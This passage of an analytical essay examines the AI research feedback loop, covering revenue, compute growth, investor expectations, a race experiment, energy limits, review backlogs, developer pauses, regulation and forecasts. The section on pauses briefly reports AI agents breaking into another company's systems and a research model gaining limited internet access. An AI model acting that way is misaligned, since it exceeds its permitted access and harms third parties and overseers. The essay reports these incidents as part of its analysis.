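Capability, revenue and computing power also reinforce one another, and every link in this loop exists. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue is growing around threefold a year. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year.

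These growth rates don't reveal how much one causes another. Suppose that computing power alone caused the growth in revenue. Then 1% more computing power would bring in about 0.92% more revenue. But software efficiency has been tripling each year as well, and if it deserves equal credit, the figure drops to 0.48%. Revenue would have to rise by more than 1% for this loop to accelerate by itself. (The arithmetic is crude, since it compares some companies' revenue with the whole world's computers and ignores falling chip prices.)

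Investors can keep the loop going even if revenue falls short. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares to the public on 19 November 2026, the largest such offering on record. The sale was worth more than a year of the company's revenue, which by Mowshowitz's figures was running at about $67 billion a year in the third quarter.

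The gain therefore depends partly on what people expect of AI. Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price of $83 within a week, according to *Fortune*, and by 4 December they were about 45% above it. The company's models did not change that much in two weeks. If investors lost confidence, spending could fall while capability and revenue were still rising. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on how changes in capability affect the cost of raising money.

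| Link | Known | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability to revenue | Revenue triples each year | Revenue from one more point of capability |
| Revenue to spending | Share sales add to what customers pay | How investors respond to capability |
| Spending to computing power | Capacity grows 3.3-fold a year | What an extra dollar buys when chips are short |
| Computing power to capability | Scores rise steadily as computing power multiplies | Training figures for most models since 2024 |

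A wider version of the loop runs through the whole economy, and the evidence for it is even thinner. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. An AI company's revenue can grow very fast while this wider loop remains weak.

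### Does competition erode caution?

If one developer takes a risk to get ahead, its rivals may feel they have to do the same. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied this with 338 people who played an online game in pairs.

In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moves a player one step forward, while Unsafe moves them one and a half steps and earns them more straight away. The game lasts nine rounds on average, and whoever has gone further wins 100 points, which the players share if they tie. But anyone who wins or ties may then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

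The payoffs create a strong temptation. These are the expected points in a nine-round game when the maximum risk is 90%:

| Choices | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 |
| Player 1 chooses Unsafe once, Player 2 never | 99 | 9 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 7 | 7 |

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

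The clearest other pattern they found was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe just after their opponent had, with odds about 1.8 times as high. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. One Unsafe choice would therefore make the opponent's next choice 15 percentage points more likely to be Unsafe, and the response to that only about 2 points more likely (0.15 × 0.15). If imitation were the only effect, this loop would fade almost at once.

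The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the coefficients imply that a lead slightly raised the odds.

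Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition adds to risk-taking. Participants also bore all the danger of the risks they took, while much of the harm from an unsafe AI could fall on others. Companies have boards, lawyers and reputations, and their races last years. The experiment makes it plausible that rivals copy each other's risks, but putting its numbers into a model of AI companies would be a mistake.

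### Power, chips and building sites

As AI companies buy chips and electricity faster, the queues for both grow longer, which slows further growth. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies. AI accounts for about three quarters of the increase. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026) reports that slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment are limiting growth.

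If AI computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would grow nearly 400-fold in five years. If AI used only a tenth of the roughly 485 terawatt-hours of electricity that data centres consumed in 2025, its electricity use would grow about ninefold by 2030 on the agency's projection. Computers would then have to do more than 40 times as much work per unit of electricity to sustain that growth in capacity. Unless the agency has badly underestimated the power supply, computing capacity will probably grow more slowly than it does now.

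Local opposition adds to the delays. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. That is about a tenth of the roughly $800 billion that Anthropic alone has committed to computing. Some of the cancelled projects may also move elsewhere.

These shortages slow the loop through revenue more than the loop through research. An AI company can run better software on the computers it already has, as long as experiments don't need ever more computing power.

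### Work that waits for checking

When AI speeds up one stage of work, unfinished work can pile up at the next. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same problem in records of 300 million work events at 718 firms. Firms that adopted AI coding agents wrote more code, but reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and software output rose by less than coding productivity. If writing code takes half the time on a job and becomes ten times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1.8 times as fast, and time spent reviewing poor code can cancel part of that gain.

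Checking slows AI research, but this may not last, because AI can also help with checking. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold sessions to help colleagues fix broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as coding agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. A company under pressure can also check less, which would speed up research and make it more dangerous.

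### Pauses and regulation

Developers sometimes pause work on purpose. After its agents broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. Each time, a dangerous event led to a response that slowed further work, as a balancing loop should. OpenAI paused while its rivals carried on, so competition doesn't always override caution.

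A two-week pause delays everything by about two weeks, but it doesn't lower the loop's gain unless the developer changes its practices afterwards. OpenAI did introduce stricter monitoring and security, but a restriction can easily fail to weaken the loop. In August the company placed extra limits on a model called Astra, and the computing power used for Astra-class training fell by 59% the following week. Researchers moved their work to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so total use hardly changed.

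*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist wants AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to make safety rules mandatory. Governments have already shown they can act quickly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to *Lawfare*, but the models were available again by 1 July. Withdrawing a model also doesn't necessarily stop its developer from using it for its own research.

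Regulators who want to slow the research loop must first be able to observe it. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their newest systems internally before anyone else does, and that current reporting rules either don't properly cover this use or don't specify what to report. A government that relies on published models will therefore react late.

### The measurement that would divide the forecasters

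Forecasts based on much the same evidence differ by more than a decade:

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Expert panel, August 2025 | 20% chance that growth in effective computing power triples by 2029 (8% among skilled general forecasters) |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, May 2026 | 60% chance that an AI can build its own successor by the end of 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster, November 2026 | AI matches the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 |
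| Ege Erdil, AI researcher, November 2026 | 20% chance, before 2029, of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert; median of 2040 for full automation |

(Cunningham and colleagues cite the first two. Patel's forecast comes from *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, and Erdil's from a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.)

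The forecasts concern different events, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. A 20% chance within about two years is also far too high to leave out of a threat model. But Patel changed position in 2026, largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics, while Erdil still expects full automation to take much longer.

Mathematics is a good test of what AI can do, but it reveals little about the research loop because proofs need no expensive experiments and a computer can check them. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could improve very quickly at work that is easy to check, including parts of AI research, without improving as quickly at everything else. They also cite Erdil among those who argue that a lack of good data could hold AI back.

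Better estimates of r wouldn't resolve this. Erdil helped write the 2024 review that found a high r possible, but still expects a long wait. Forecasters need to know how much faster research progresses when AI becomes one point more capable *while computing power stays the same*.

An AI company could measure this by randomly giving some research teams its newest model and others an older one, while keeping their computers the same. Suppose the two models are five points apart on the capabilities index. If r is 1, the loop becomes self-sustaining only if teams with the newer model improve software about 2.2 times as fast as the others. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 9% a point implies that they would be about 1.5 times as fast. The company would have to count only improvements that also work in its largest models, or the result would again depend on whether findings from small experiments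 hold in large models.

Doubling the computing power of half the teams in each group would also help settle Whitfill and Wu's question. If the newer model made a large difference only to teams with extra computing power, that would suggest a longer wait. If it made a large difference with the usual amount, and the difference grew with each new model, that would support those who expect rapid acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues suggest similar experiments but recognise they would be expensive. A cheaper substitute is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.
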